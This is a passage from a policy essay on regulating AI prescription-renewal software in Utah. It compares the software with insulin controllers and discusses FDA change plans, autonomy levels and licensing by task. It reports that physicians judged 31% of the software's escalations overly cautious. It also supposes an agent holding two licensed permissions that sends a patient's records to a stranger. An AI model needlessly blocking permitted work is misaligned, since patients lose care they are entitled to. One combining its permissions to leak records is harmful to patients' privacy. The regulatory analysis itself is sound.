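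The samples are also small. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Utah's decision to require 250 prescriptions in each drug group is an improvement, because 250 safe renewals of allergy pills provide little evidence about blood thinners. FDA similarly requires separate evidence for young children.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board wanted the state's AI prescribing pilot suspended. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact and argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that if a patient mentions, for example, a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal, a clinician has to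 judge whether the drug is the cause.

The state can reply that many patients don't get that judgment now. In its memorandum, it describes ordinary clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient, though it concedes that precise national data are scarce. The comparison with ordinary care matters, but the pilot would have to measure what happens to patients to settle it. About three months in, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. In this respect, Utah's pilots are closer to an early feasibility study than to the randomized trial that preceded Control-IQ's authorization.

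### Software that changes after approval

Evidence about one version of a system is weaker evidence about the next. Some insulin controllers adjust themselves, but usually only a few settings within fixed limits. When a developer retrains or replaces a language model, any part of its behavior may change.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to FDA for authorization along with its device. Under FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as Medtronic can with SmartGuard.

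This kind of plan suits changes that a manufacturer can specify in advance. Engineers can measure a new glucose sensor's accuracy against a minimum. A new language model may handle kidney disease better and pregnancy worse than the old one, and the manufacturer would find out only if its tests covered both.

Doctronic's results show how an ordinary improvement could create this problem. The software escalated 280 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious, so about 87 were unnecessary and 193 were justified. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the tuning turned all 87 into renewals but also let through 5% of the justified cases, about 10 patients who needed a physician would get an automatic renewal instead. The earlier agreement rate would not reflect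 these errors because it was measured before the change.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned about such "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she worries that a vendor may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny as before. Utah's review stages depend on the number of patients and prescriptions, not on the software version. It would also be sensible to run each new version on a fixed set of past cases, including the justified escalations, and to restore full physician review after any major change.

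### Can one autonomy level describe these systems?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the agent. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only watch or stop the agent. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability.

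The MiniMed 670G doesn't fit on a single level:

| Decision | What the user does | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Basal insulin every five minutes | Nothing, but can switch automatic control off | 5, observer |
| Correction bolus | Accepts or declines the recommended dose | 4, approver |
| Meal bolus | Enters the carbohydrates and delivers the dose | 1, operator |

The average level is a little over 3, which would make the user a consultant, but that role doesn't fit any of these decisions. A parent told the pump was "level 5" might expect it to handle the insulin for lunch, while one told it was "level 1" might get up all night to adjust the insulin.

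The Utah pilots add another difficulty because they involve two people, a patient who asks for a renewal and a physician who reviews it. In the first stage the physician is an approver. Later, physicians check only a sample and are closer to observers, so the software's level of autonomy could rise even if the software stayed the same.

Levels are still useful as shorthand for a single decision. To describe a whole system, a regulator needs a list of its decisions, with the limits, the supervisor and how to revoke authority for each. Even that list doesn't determine how much evidence to require. Nolla's and Legion's systems are at about the same level in their later stages, but a mistake with a psychiatric drug can do far more harm than one with an acne cream.

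### Licensing agents task by task

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for a licensing framework for AI, according to TechTarget. Utah's agreements already resemble licenses for particular tasks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says each one covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the medical board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), describes each agreement as a controlled test of one way of delivering a service.

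The case for licensing AI systems task by task is strong. Examiners who license a physician can assume that someone who understands kidney disease also understands what pregnancy is. An AI system may do one task very well and fail at another that looks easier, so a general license would rest on a poor assumption. Task licenses also limit the effects of a failure, since a regulator can withdraw permission to renew flecainide without stopping renewals of allergy drugs. The insulin precedent shows that authority can expand considerably this way. Controllers went from stopping insulin to giving correction boluses without anyone having to decide whether machines could be trusted with medicine in general.

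A license also has to make someone accountable. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance for AI-related risks or self-insure. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later stages that physician may not have seen the case. Insurance and a named physician make it easier for an injured patient to find someone to sue, but they don't give the physician a chance to prevent the error.

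Opponents of AI prescribing have generally not discussed insulin pumps. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, accepts that AI tools can help but told the Los Angeles Times that they shouldn't practice medicine on their own, according to HealthDay. He doubts that they can meet the high standards this would require. Someone who shares his view could argue that closed loops are a misleading analogy because they succeeded under unusually favorable conditions: one drug, a physical sensor, rapid feedback and no deliberately false input. On that argument, their success doesn't justify confidence in an agent that has none of these advantages.

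Combinations of tasks are an even bigger problem for the analogy. Suppose a clinic's agent has one license to read medical records and another to send emails. It may perform each task safely in testing, but with both permissions it can send a patient's records to a stranger. Ten separately licensed tasks form 45 pairs, before counting larger groups, and nobody can list every way an agent might combine a browser, an inbox and a database. Propofol and norepinephrine loops running in one patient have a small version of this problem, but engineers can write down how the two drugs interact and test the loops together.

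Despite the objection, task licensing could still work for systems like Doctronic's, which have one task and few possible actions. For a general agent, a regulator would have to license the whole set of tools together and treat each added tool as a new application. That would make approval slower and more expensive, and developers who want agents to take on new tasks freely would probably oppose it.
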